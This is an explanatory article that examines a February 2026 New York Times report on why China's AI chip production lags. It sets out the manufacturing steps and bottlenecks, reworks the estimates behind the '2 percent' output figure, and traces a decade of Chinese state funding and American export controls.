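# China's AI chip production and The New York Times report of February 2026 on why it lags

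## What the report said, and how an AI chip is made

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor specialised for the calculations of artificial intelligence models. Most of the best ones come from one international supply chain. American firms, above all Nvidia, design them, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and South Korean companies lead in the memory inside them. China has tried for more than a decade to build the whole supply chain at home. *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) describes how American pressure made this effort more important. In 2019 the United States cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, from American technology, and three years later it extended its restrictions to the whole Chinese chip industry.

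The New York Times published *How China Built a Chip Industry, and Why It's Still Not Enough* (Tobin, 2026) on 14 February 2026. The article opens at a conference in Beijing that January, where executives from Tencent, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and other companies agreed that one of them could soon lead the world in AI, but that a shortage of fast chips was holding them back. American export controls, not a lack of money, had kept Chinese firms from buying the most advanced machines made by ASML, a Dutch company whose equipment prints circuits onto silicon. Chinese memory production was far behind, and Chinese factories made fewer and slower chips than their foreign competitors.

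### Who said what

The article's main claims rest on quite different kinds of authority.

| Claim | Whose word | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms will make 2 percent as many AI chips as foreign firms in 2026 | Tim Fist, a director at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank | Forecast, on record |
| Firms outside China will make 70 times as much memory capacity in 2026 | Tim Fist | Forecast, on record |
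| Huawei needs almost two more years to match Nvidia's current chips | Huawei | Company's forecast about itself |
| Manufacturing volume "is going to be an issue" | Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the advisory firm Trivium China | Forecast, on record |
| Even Huawei "is fighting an uphill battle" | Xiaomeng Lu, a director at the consultancy Eurasia Group | Judgement, on record |
| Huawei's history is China's in miniature: cut off, then scrambling to build its own | Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution | Judgement, on record |
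| Huawei's AI chips contain key foreign-made components | "Analysts" | Unnamed sources |
| China's leading chip manufacturer struggles to make enough chips, and those it makes are prone to defects and use more power | "Experts and people who work in the industry" | Unnamed sources |
| Two Chinese AI start-ups, Zhipu and MiniMax, spend far more on cloud services than they earn | Their filings with the Hong Kong Stock Exchange | Documents |
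| China has spent more than $150 billion on its chip drive | No source given | The newspaper's own statement |

Both numerical comparisons of output come from Fist. Tobin reports them without the calculation, and they are forecasts for a year that was then only six weeks old. Fist's institute also takes part in the American debate over chip exports. In March, IFP (2026) estimated that a new rule allowing sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip could bring Chinese laboratories about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year. The 2 percent figure could still be right, but it is one analyst's forecast, not a production statistic.

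The report's sourcing is weakest in its account of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which makes chips for Huawei. Much of the explanation for China's low output depends on this account, but Tobin doesn't name anyone who gave it, and SMIC did not respond to a request for comment. The unnamed analysts' claim about foreign components has firmer support. According to the research group Epoch AI, a teardown (taking a chip apart to see who made its pieces) of Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025 found silicon from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

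In September 2026, Huawei said that its next AI processor, the Ascend 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The earlier date does not show when Huawei will match Nvidia or how many chips it can make.

### From a drawing to a working system

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, which engineers call a die, or the finished device. A finished AI chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which first arrived in late 2024, contains two large logic dies that do the calculations and eight stacks of memory dies that store data and feed it to the logic dies.

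The first step is design. Nvidia designs chips but owns no factories. Its chief executive has put the company's spending on its modern chip designs at more than $10 billion, Tom's Hardware reported. Huawei plays the same role in China, designing Ascend chips for AI and Kirin chips for phones. Designs have to fit what factories can make. Lithography machines print circuit patterns by projecting light through a plate called a reticle, which limits a single logic die to roughly 850 square millimetres. Nvidia wanted more silicon than that for its Blackwell chip, so it placed two dies of nearly the maximum size side by side and joined them with a link that carries 10 terabytes per second. Nvidia says software can treat the pair as one processor, with 208 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing.

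The design then goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips that other firms design. Nvidia uses Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which by common estimates holds about 90 percent of the world's capacity for advanced chips. China's leading foundry, SMIC, took in a record $9.3 billion in 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW.

A foundry starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across, on which it makes many dies at once. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, an introduction published by ASML, goes through the cycle:

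1. Machines deposit a thin film of material on the wafer and cover it with a light-sensitive coating, the resist.
2. A lithography machine shines light through the reticle and shrinks the pattern onto the resist.
3. Developing washes away part of the resist, and gases or chemical baths etch the pattern that this exposes.
4. A beam of charged atoms changes how well selected areas conduct electricity, which turns them into transistors.

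The factory repeats this for each layer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, each aligned with the others to within nanometres, and ASML's *How microchips are made* says that going from design to mass production can take up to four months. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Coarser layers need only the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, notes that only ASML makes EUV machines. A ban on one company's product can therefore hold back a whole country's factories.

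Foundries label each generation of their manufacturing technology with a number called the process node, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area. The number is no longer the size of anything on the chip, and companies have some freedom in choosing it. TSMC makes Blackwell on a process it markets as 4 nm, which Epoch AI counts as part of the 5 nm family.

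Many of the dies on a finished wafer do not work, since a single speck of dust in the wrong place can spoil one. The share that works is called the yield. For Blackwell's logic dies, Epoch AI assumes a yield between 40 and 70 percent, most likely about 60. If flaws land at random with a density D, the chance that a die of area A has none is roughly e^(−DA), so yield falls exponentially as die area grows. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of those dies work, the same factory, with the same density of flaws, would get a yield of only 12 percent on dies of 800 square millimetres. This is one reason why a foundry that can supply a phone maker may still struggle with AI chips. The industry counts factory capacity in wafers per month, so estimating the number of chips also requires the die size and the yield.

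Memory dies are made in separate factories, on separate wafers. The logic dies sit idle whenever data arrive too slowly, and ordinary memory, connected through a circuit board, cannot keep up. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Its makers cut vertical channels through the memory dies, fill the channels with copper, grind the silicon down to tens of micrometres, and stack the dies with tiny solder joints between them. Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 version of the chip, has eight stacks of twelve dies, so each chip needs 96 working memory dies alongside its two logic dies. The stacks together hold 288 gigabytes and deliver 8 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second in Nvidia's H100 of 2022. The leading makers of memory are SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity.

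A packaging plant joins the logic dies and memory stacks by setting them close together on an interposer, a base with dense copper wiring that gives them thousands of short connections. Packaging requires its own machines and skills, and it can be done far from the foundry. When TSMC produced the first Blackwell wafer in Arizona, the silicon still had to go to Taiwan to be joined to the memory, because the packaging plant was there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S*.

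A failed package is expensive because nobody can recover its dies and memory. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost of the first Blackwell model. Memory is by far the largest item. The two logic dies cost about $900, packaging costs $1,100, and failed packages add around $1,000 to the cost of each good one, though that last figure could be anywhere from $420 to $1,700. At an assumed $17,000 per wafer, $900 for a pair of logic dies implies that each wafer yields enough good dies for about 19 chips.

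Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's AI chips are finished five months after production of their memory wafers starts. A forecast using this assumption would count wafers that a Chinese memory factory starts after July toward the following year's chip output.

A finished chip is of limited use alone, because training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of them. Nvidia wires 72 Blackwell chips into one rack, where each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others. Each can send only about 100 gigabytes per second outside the rack. Engineers call such a group a scale-up domain. The larger it is and the faster its links, the more nearly its chips can work as one machine. Huawei, whose individual chips are weaker, already links 384 of them this way.

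### The slowest step

Each Blackwell chip needs two working logic dies and eight working memory stacks. A manufacturer with two million logic dies but only 800,000 stacks could finish at most 100,000 chips, even if packaging never failed, and would have 1.8 million logic dies left over.

Nvidia and its American competitors have had this problem too. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98 to 99 percent of TSMC's available advanced packaging capacity in the winter of 2024–25. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the bottleneck. By the last quarter of 2025, the same four companies were taking 97 percent of the world's HBM. They used only about 10 percent of TSMC's advanced logic capacity over that year, so more logic wafers would have helped them little.

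According to MERICS, China is a leader in assembling, testing and packaging chips, but it is behind in making advanced ones and short of the tools to do so. A designer can partly work around a shortage, as Huawei has with a version of its 2026 AI chip that probably uses slower, more plentiful memory and suits fewer tasks. A country can fall short at any step of production, and the slowest step limits its output. Epoch AI concludes that for Huawei in 2026, that step is high-bandwidth memory.

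## How much China produces: checking the 2 percent figure

Estimates of AI chip output can differ widely depending on whether they count chips or total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, but that those chips will provide less than 4 percent as much computing power. Fist's 2 percent figure is almost certainly a measure of computing power, though it reads like a count of chips. As a measure of computing power it is fairly accurate, although later estimates are closer to 3 percent.

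### Adding up unlike chips

Analysts compare chips of different strength by converting them into multiples of one well-known chip. The most common unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of shipments, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

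"8-bit" means that the chip stores each number using eight binary digits. Shorter numbers make the calculation faster but less exact. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because AI companies now use them widely. Nvidia's newest chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 can't do.

Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in 2026 is 1.5 million chips, of which about 430,000 are the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading model of 2025, and 1.07 million are the newer Ascend 950. On paper, a 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 only about 0.5. The 910Cs are therefore worth roughly 340,000 H100-equivalents and the 950s 540,000, for a total of 880,000. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100-equivalents, because the average Nvidia chip of 2026 is worth nearly four H100s.

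A B300-equivalent works the same way, with Nvidia's B300 of 2025 as the reference chip. Fist's institute, the Institute for Progress (IFP), prefers this unit and bases it on "total processing performance", the measure used in the American export rules. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the format, using whichever supported format gives the highest result. An H100 scores about 15,800. A B300, which can do 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, scores 60,000 and so counts as 3.8 H100s. On 8-bit operations alone, the B300 manages 5,000 trillion per second against the H100's 1,979 trillion, so it counts as 2.5 H100s, about a third less.

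### Where the 2 percent comes from

Tobin printed Fist's forecast without the calculation behind it, so its source can only be inferred. The most likely source is *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which Fist co-wrote and IFP published in October, less than four months before the article. Fist's other number in the article, that companies outside China would make 70 times as much memory, also appears in that paper, where it refers to high-bandwidth memory.

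The calculation starts with two forecasts of what Huawei would make in 2026, and they point in opposite directions. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the work of a semiconductor research firm, put Huawei's output for 2025 at 805,000 chips. IFP gives the firm's estimate for that year as 146,000 B300-equivalents and cites its forecast that manufacturing bottlenecks would cut the total to 62,000 in 2026. Bloomberg expected growth instead, from 95,000 to 160,000. The institute took the average of the two forecasts, 111,000. It then added half, because the brokerage Bernstein had estimated that all other Chinese designers together produced half as much computing power as Huawei in 2025. That gives 167,000 B300-equivalents for China, against 6.89 million for American firms:

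167,000 ÷ 6,890,000 ≈ 2.4 percent

Had the institute relied on SemiAnalysis alone, the answer would have been 1.3 percent. With Bloomberg alone it would have been 3.5.

The American total needed more steps, since the institute had to work out Nvidia's production from its revenue.

1. The institute projected that Nvidia would take in about $154.7 billion from data-centre computing in its 2026 fiscal year, which nearly coincides with calendar 2025. It assumed that 80 percent of the chips sold were Blackwells, at an average price of about $45,800, and that the rest were H100s. That works out at 2.97 million Blackwells and 743,000 H100s, or 2.31 million B300-equivalents.
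2. Customers already had Nvidia chips worth 1.02 million B300-equivalents at the end of 2024, so the stock a year later came to about 3.34 million. The institute assumed that this stock would grow 2.3 times during 2026, to 7.68 million. Nvidia would have to make 4.34 million B300-equivalents in 2026 to get there.
3. Nvidia takes 63 percent of TSMC's capacity for the advanced packaging that virtually all American AI chips need. Dividing 4.34 million by 0.63 gives 6.89 million for all American designers.

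The growth factor of 2.3 is an assumption made before the year it covers had begun. Dividing by 0.63 is valid only if Google, Amazon and AMD get about as much computing power from each unit of packaging capacity as Nvidia does, which the institute considers likely. "American" chips here are those designed by American companies, wherever they are made, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. So Tobin's "foreign firms" are in effect American chip designers and their Asian suppliers.

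The institute's report leads with a different ratio, a 31-fold American advantage, which is easy to confuse with the 2 percent figure. That ratio compares what each country would get if no American chips reached China, assuming a quarter of American output goes to partner countries. For production alone, the same figures give a ratio of 41 to 1.

If Fist's number came from this calculation, the article described it loosely. Tobin wrote that Chinese companies would make "2 percent as many A.I. chips", but the calculation compares computing power. Leaving out smaller designers on both sides, Chinese companies made around a tenth as many chips as American ones in 2025. According to Epoch AI, Huawei made roughly 800,000 AI chips that year and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, sold about 110,000. Epoch AI's figures for the American companies are about 4.5 million for Nvidia and around 1.1 million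 for Amazon. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts Google's output at about 3 million. *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's (2026) testimony to a US Senate committee in June, repeated the institute's estimates with the right unit, as a share of "advanced AI computing capacity".

### How other estimates compare

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. McGuire tested that idea with two cases for 2026. In the median case, Huawei makes one million chips, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, with under 3 percent of Nvidia's total computing power. In the aggressive case, Huawei makes two million chips, with between 4 and 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power. Nvidia makes 6.75 million chips in both cases, so the number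 of chips Huawei makes would be 15 percent of Nvidia's in the median case and 30 percent in the aggressive one.

McGuire presented the aggressive case as going well beyond what most analysts believed. But its 2025 figure of 800,000 chips is the number Epoch AI now considers most likely. Epoch AI's 2026 figure of 1.5 million is exactly halfway between the two cases.

That estimate dates from September 2026, when most of the year's evidence was available. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) calculate that Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia and that each has about a seventh of the computing power, so Huawei's total is roughly 25 times smaller. At the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's total is still only 6 percent of Nvidia's.

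McGuire and Epoch AI compare one company with another, whereas the 2 percent figure compares China with everyone else. Their figures can be converted using the institute's assumption that Nvidia accounts for 63 percent of American output. Epoch AI's 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia would then imply about 36.5 million for all American designers, and Huawei's 880,000 would be 2.4 percent of that.

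The institute's 2.4 percent includes every Chinese designer, while Epoch AI's matching figure covers only Huawei. To make the estimates comparable, the table uses the institute's 63 percent for Nvidia's share and its extra half for the other Chinese companies throughout.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei compared with Nvidia | Huawei compared with all US designers | All Chinese designers compared with all US designers |
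|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, average of two forecasts | 2.6% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| McGuire, median case | under 3% | under 1.9% | under 2.8% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 4–5% | 2.5–3.2% | 3.8–4.7% |
| Epoch AI, median | 3.8% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Epoch AI, upper end | 6% | 3.8% | 5.7% |

The first and last columns of percentages are nearly the same because the two adjustments almost cancel out. Adding the other American designers shrinks the share by a little over a third, and adding the other Chinese designers raises it by half. The ratio of Huawei to Nvidia is therefore a decent approximation of China's share, if both assumptions are about right.

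The number format can account for the remaining gap between the institute's 2.4 percent and Epoch AI's 3.6 percent. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (December 2025) recalculated the 31-fold advantage in two ways. The advantage falls to 21-fold if AI companies use Nvidia's newest chips only for 8-bit calculation, and rises to 49-fold if they make full use of 4-bit calculation. The corresponding shares of production are 3.6 percent and 1.5 percent. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations, and its figure matches IFP's 8-bit figure.

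The institute's forecast and Epoch AI's figures agree on the ratio between Huawei and Nvidia, but not on the amounts. In 8-bit terms, the institute's forecast amounts to about 420,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 11 million for Nvidia, and Epoch AI has about twice as much for each. If Epoch AI is right, the October 2025 forecast was far too low for both companies, but by nearly the same factor, so the percentage was still about right.

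Which format gives the fairer comparison depends on the work. According to IFP, AI companies had not yet used the extra 4-bit speed to train large models in late 2025, and memory is usually the limit when a finished model generates answers. China's effective share shrinks as developers learn to use 4-bit calculation, though Huawei's Ascend 950 also supports the format.

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence because they are not independent. All three groups draw on SemiAnalysis, so a mistake there could affect all three estimates. The institute and McGuire also argue that the United States should keep its export controls, and the institute wants tighter ones on chipmaking machines. A low figure for Chinese output supports their position, since it suggests that the controls work and that American chips would add to China's supply instead of taking sales from Huawei. Still,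 neither used only the lowest inputs. McGuire published a case with twice as many chips as the median one, and the institute chose a measure that puts its result in the middle of its own range.

### What could make the figure wrong

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips. The low figure comes from the US Commerce Department, and Epoch AI suspects it may cover only chips made entirely within China. IFP acknowledges that projections of Chinese production are generally based on models of factory capacity, without direct evidence that China has ever made Huawei's AI chips domestically. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also counts in H100-equivalents, expresses hope that the American government secretly has a credible estimate.

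By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei would have to make more than six million chips, about four times the estimate, to reach a tenth of American output. Epoch AI based its estimate on the memory that Huawei can get, including old stockpiles and smuggled goods, so hidden production on that scale would need a hidden supply of memory several times larger than the known one. An error of a factor of two is easy to believe, given the spread of estimates for 2025, but a factor of four is much harder to believe.

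A stricter definition of "Chinese" would lower the figure, because both SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI include Huawei chips with foreign parts. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's lead in 2026 grows from about 25-fold to nearly 200-fold when it counts only the chips Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's output is then about half a percent of Nvidia's. That count is arguably too strict, because it leaves out 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory that may also be Chinese. Even so, the 2 percent figure overstates China's self-sufficiency.

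All of these figures are also based on the chips' specifications, not their measured performance. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that a 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, McGuire notes, although its specifications suggest 80 percent. Less mature software is one reason. If every Huawei chip fell short of its specifications by the same proportion, Huawei's output would drop from 2.4 to 1.8 percent of American output. When Epoch AI compares how fast the chips can move data to and from memory instead of how fast they can calculate, Huawei's total under the strict definition rises from half a percent of Nvidia's to 1.4 percent.

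The extra half for other Chinese designers looks too high. Cambricon's 110,000 chips of 2025 each had about a quarter of an H100's computing power, so they added only about 5 percent to Huawei's total. If the company reaches its target of 500,000 chips in 2026, and they are no more powerful, it will add about 15 percent. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* also mentions sizeable shipments by Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing production at 80 percent, so all the other designers together add a quarter to Huawei's total. With that adjustment, Epoch AI's estimate for China comes to 3 percent of American output, which is probably the best single figure available.

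Nvidia's share of the American total makes less difference. McGuire estimates that Google's 2025 chips had 34 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, so Nvidia can't have had more than about 75 percent of the total, and counting Amazon and AMD would lower that limit. Huawei's share would rise from 2.4 percent to 2.9 percent if Nvidia had 75 percent of the total, and fall to 2.1 percent if Nvidia had only 55 percent.

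### What is known of 2026 shipments

Huawei does not disclose how many AI chips it sells, so the forecasts can't be checked against an official total. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, the same as Epoch AI's estimate. On the institute's scale, that is about 230,000 B300-equivalents, well above even Bloomberg's forecast of 160,000. At that volume, the decline that SemiAnalysis predicted would not have happened.

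Revenue gives some reason for doubt. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* gives a figure of $12 billion, which would be only $8,000 per chip if Huawei sold 1.5 million of them. Cambricon got about $8,500 per chip in 2025 for chips with half the power of an Ascend 950, and Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the better-equipped version of the 950. Perhaps Huawei ships fewer chips than it planned, or perhaps it keeps many for its own data centres and does not book them as sales. If the average price were $20,000, $12 billion would come from selling 600,000 chips, and Huawei's output alone would equal about 1 percent of American output.

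For 2025, however, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 530,000 H100-equivalents, or about 140,000 B300-equivalents. That is 3.8 percent of the institute's American total for that year, near the top of the 1 to 4 percent range the institute gave for Huawei.

*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its Connect conference in September 2026 that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) described forecasts that Huawei and Cambricon would take a much larger share of China's AI server market. Huawei's share could grow even if its production did not, because Nvidia has been selling less there.

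## A decade of state money, and the American controls that met it

In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for the chip industry with targets up to 2030. CSIS (2026), a Washington think tank, dates China's first industrial policy for chips to 1994 and finds that two decades of state-owned champions and joint ventures had achieved little.

In the translation that The Wire China (2025) published, the targets were mass production at 28 to 32 nm for 2015 and at 14 to 16 nm for 2020. The target for 2030 was for "the main links" of the industry to reach an advanced international level and for a number of Chinese companies to rank among the world's best. It named no process node.

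That is much less than a promise to make every chip at home. Later summaries make the goal sound bolder. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, describes it as global leadership in all major segments by 2030. But one target for 2020 was for foreign companies to be buying Chinese chipmaking machines and materials, which suggests that China was not planning to cut itself off. According to CSIS, self-reliance became an explicit goal only in the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, after the American restrictions had begun.

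### Subsidies and blacklists, 2014 to 2020

The guidelines came with a national investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, which buys shares in chip companies. In July 2014 Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported a planned size of 120 billion yuan, or $19.3 billion. The fund raised 139 billion yuan and put it into 23 companies by May 2018, according to ChinaTalk's *China's SME Industrial Policy*. The finance ministry was the fund's largest shareholder, with 36 percent. State-owned banks and companies also contributed, according to *China Aggressively Targets Support for its Domestic Semiconductor Industry* (2016), by the law firm King & Spalding.

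Provinces and cities added their own funds, and some subsidise individual jobs. Under the Xiamen Municipal Government's 2022 support measures, *厦门市进一步加快推进集成电路产业发展的若干措施*, the most senior engineers the city's chip companies recruit can each receive a million yuan over three years.

In 2015 the government launched Made in China 2025, a broader industrial programme. It aimed for 40 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023). Foreign partners were still welcome. In 2016 the American chip designer Qualcomm and the province of Guizhou set up a joint venture to design server processors. The venture closed three years later.

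The first major American action was against ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, which had sold American technology to Iran. Baker McKenzie's *Commerce Department Terminates ZTE Denial Order Issued April 15, 2018* gives the sequence. In March 2016 the Commerce Department put ZTE on its Entity List, which names organisations that American companies may supply only with a licence. A year later ZTE agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, and the department suspended a seven-year ban on ZTE buying American goods, which it then activated in April 2018.

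ZTE depended on American chips, so the ban soon stopped most of its operations. The ban ended in July 2018, after the company had paid another $1 billion and placed $400 million in escrow, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). ZTE had already paid $892 million under the 2017 settlement. The two years are easy to confuse. CSIS, for example, dates ZTE's addition to the Entity List to 2018, the year of the ban.

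American Affairs' *The Future of China's Semiconductor Industry* reports that Beijing reacted by starting a five-year project in 2018 to replace foreign, mostly American, hardware and software in critical information systems. In the same period, American officials pressed the Dutch government to block an EUV machine that SMIC had ordered from ASML.

The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Huawei could still get its most advanced chips, because TSMC made them in Taiwan and the restriction covered few goods made abroad. A year later the department began requiring a licence for chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools or software. Every advanced factory uses these, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. By then, some of Huawei's phone and network chips had caught up with Qualcomm's, according to American Affairs. The department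 added SMIC, the obvious replacement for TSMC, to the Entity List that December.

China's government responded with more money. A second phase of the Big Fund, in 2019, had about $32 billion. In August 2020 the State Council offered tax relief on a scale that depended on the process node, and China Electronics News (2020) printed the terms:

- Factories at 28 nm or below that operate for more than 15 years pay no corporate income tax for ten years.
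- Factories at 65 nm or below, with the same minimum lifetime, pay none for five years and half the normal rate for another five.
- Factories at 130 nm or below that operate for more than ten years pay none for two years and half for the next three.

A factory making 28 nm chips is therefore far easier to build than one making 7 nm chips but gets the same tax exemption. The exemption gave companies a reason to reach 28 nm, but not to go beyond it.

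### Controls on a whole industry, from 2022

In October 2022 the United States moved from targeting individual companies to restricting a whole class of technology. The rules covered AI chips with a total processing performance above 4,800 (less than a third of the H100's score) and a rate of sending data to other chips above 600 gigabytes per second. They also covered American machines, parts and services for Chinese factories making logic chips at 14 or 16 nm and below, or advanced memory.

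The rules applied only to chips that passed both thresholds. Nvidia soon designed versions for China that calculated as fast as the originals but had slower links to other chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition about links and added a limit on performance per unit area of silicon, so the rules covered those versions too.

Factories also needed machines from outside the United States. CSIS notes that Washington also claimed authority over foreign equipment containing American technology, which affected ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron. The Japanese and Dutch governments introduced their own restrictions in 2023.

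The third phase of the Big Fund followed in May 2024, with 344 billion yuan. The Economics Observatory, a British research site, says this was more than the first two phases combined. That is true in yuan, by a small margin, but not in dollars. The first two phases were worth about $52 billion at the exchange rates of their time, and the third is worth about $47 billion. According to CSIS, the new money was meant for the industry's weakest areas, including manufacturing tools and AI chips.

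In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls. Until then Chinese chip designers could buy it from South Korea. The same package restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment and put about 140 more organisations, many of them Chinese toolmakers, on the Entity List.

The United States then alternately tightened and loosened its controls on finished chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which the Trump administration withdrew in May. In April the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules, and in July it agreed to let them resume. In December it decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200. The controls that limit what China can make, those on memory and chipmaking machines, did not shift back and forth in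 this way.

In late 2025 Bloomberg reported that Beijing was planning up to €60 billion of further support, according to Institut Montaigne, a French think tank. CSIS found that the October 2025 proposal for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan used a stronger term for self-reliance than before and called for advances along the entire supply chain. DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026) describes the final plan as playing down earlier goals of chip dominance and treating chips as one part of a larger computing system. Both can be right, since a government can care less about leading the world in chips while trying harder to avoid importing them.

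### Where $150 billion comes from

Tobin gives no source for the figure of more than $150 billion, which predates most of the spending. In 2017, Fortune described a plan for $150 billion in aid between 2015 and 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association traces the figure to the 2014 guidelines, which it says called for a national fund of that size, supported by central and provincial governments. But the fund Digitimes reported at the time was about an eighth as large, so the $150 billion was probably the expected total of national and local money.

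The same number later turned up with a different meaning. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Taking Stock of China's Semiconductor Industry* (2021) puts government investment at "well over $150 billion from 2014 through 2030", a period that then had nine years to run. Its main components are:

- $73 billion in the Big Fund and more than 15 local funds
- over $50 billion in grants, share purchases and cheap loans
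- over $20 billion in possible tax savings under the 2020 rules

These add up to at least $143 billion. The first item, $73 billion, is uncertain. The association lists $21 billion and over $35 billion for the Big Fund's two phases and $25 billion for local funds, which add up to at least $81 billion.

A third kind of estimate covers only past spending. In 2024, the Boston Consulting Group and the same association estimated China's industrial policy spending on chips at $142 billion from 2014 to 2023. CSIS uses that estimate, and Tom's Hardware's *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies* compares it with $39 billion for the United States. In March 2026, CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* put public funding so far at $150 billion.

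Since the $142 billion does not include the third phase of the Big Fund, "more than $150 billion" reasonably describes what the Chinese state has committed. Calling it spending is less accurate, because much of the money bought shares that the state still owns and could sell, and the third phase will take years to invest.

Other totals depend on what the analyst includes. The Initiative for U.S.-China Dialogue on Global Issues at Georgetown University uses $100 billion for the past decade, and Institut Montaigne cites €87 billion to €140 billion. At the top end, Opportimes' *Semiconductor industry* (2023) reports $322 billion from an American congressional analysis. That total includes the $150 billion announced at the start, so it mixes planned and actual spending and may count some money twice.

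The figure is much smaller if only direct subsidies are counted. About 190 listed Chinese chip companies received 12.1 billion yuan ($1.75 billion) in direct subsidies in one year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China poured nearly $2 billion into its own semiconductor industry last year*. Ten years at that rate would come to less than an eighth of the usual total. Most of the support takes the form of investment, credit and tax relief, which are harder to value.

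The OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries, tries to value some of these subsidies by comparing the terms of companies' loans and investments with market terms. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of Finland's central bank, reports that subsidies to Chinese chipmakers have recently exceeded 8 percent of their sales, based on OECD data. Economists at the Chinese think tank CF40 object that the OECD's database includes only 147 Chinese companies from all branches of manufacturing, according to Pekingnology's *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China's Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*.

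Even the larger totals are modest compared with what the industry invests. BCG, the consulting group behind the $142 billion estimate, puts worldwide investment in wafer factories at $720 billion for the ten years before 2024. TSMC's capital spending over those years, mainly on factories and their equipment, totaled roughly $180 billion, more than the Chinese state spent on its entire chip industry, from design software to packaging.

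The Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市南沙区半导体与集成电路产业发展规划（2024-2028年）*, a plan for one district's chip industry, credits the first two phases of the Big Fund with drawing in over a trillion yuan from other investors (about $140 billion at recent exchange rates), as much as the state itself contributed. But that money was spread across many companies. More than 22,800 new chip companies registered in China in 2020 alone, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association.

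### What the money bought

By 2021 the Big Fund had invested $39 billion, 70 percent of it in manufacturing. The clearest result is in older-generation chips, usually meaning 28 nm and above, which go into cars, appliances and industrial equipment. Estimates of China's share vary. DW cites an estimate by the Rhodium Group, an American research firm, of roughly 30 percent of the world market. CSIS says China has about half of the world's capacity, but the president of the industry body SEMI China puts it at 25 percent in 2024 and expects 42 percent by 2028, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030, Eyes Domestic 7nm Line* (2026). The lower figures are easier to reconcile with each other.

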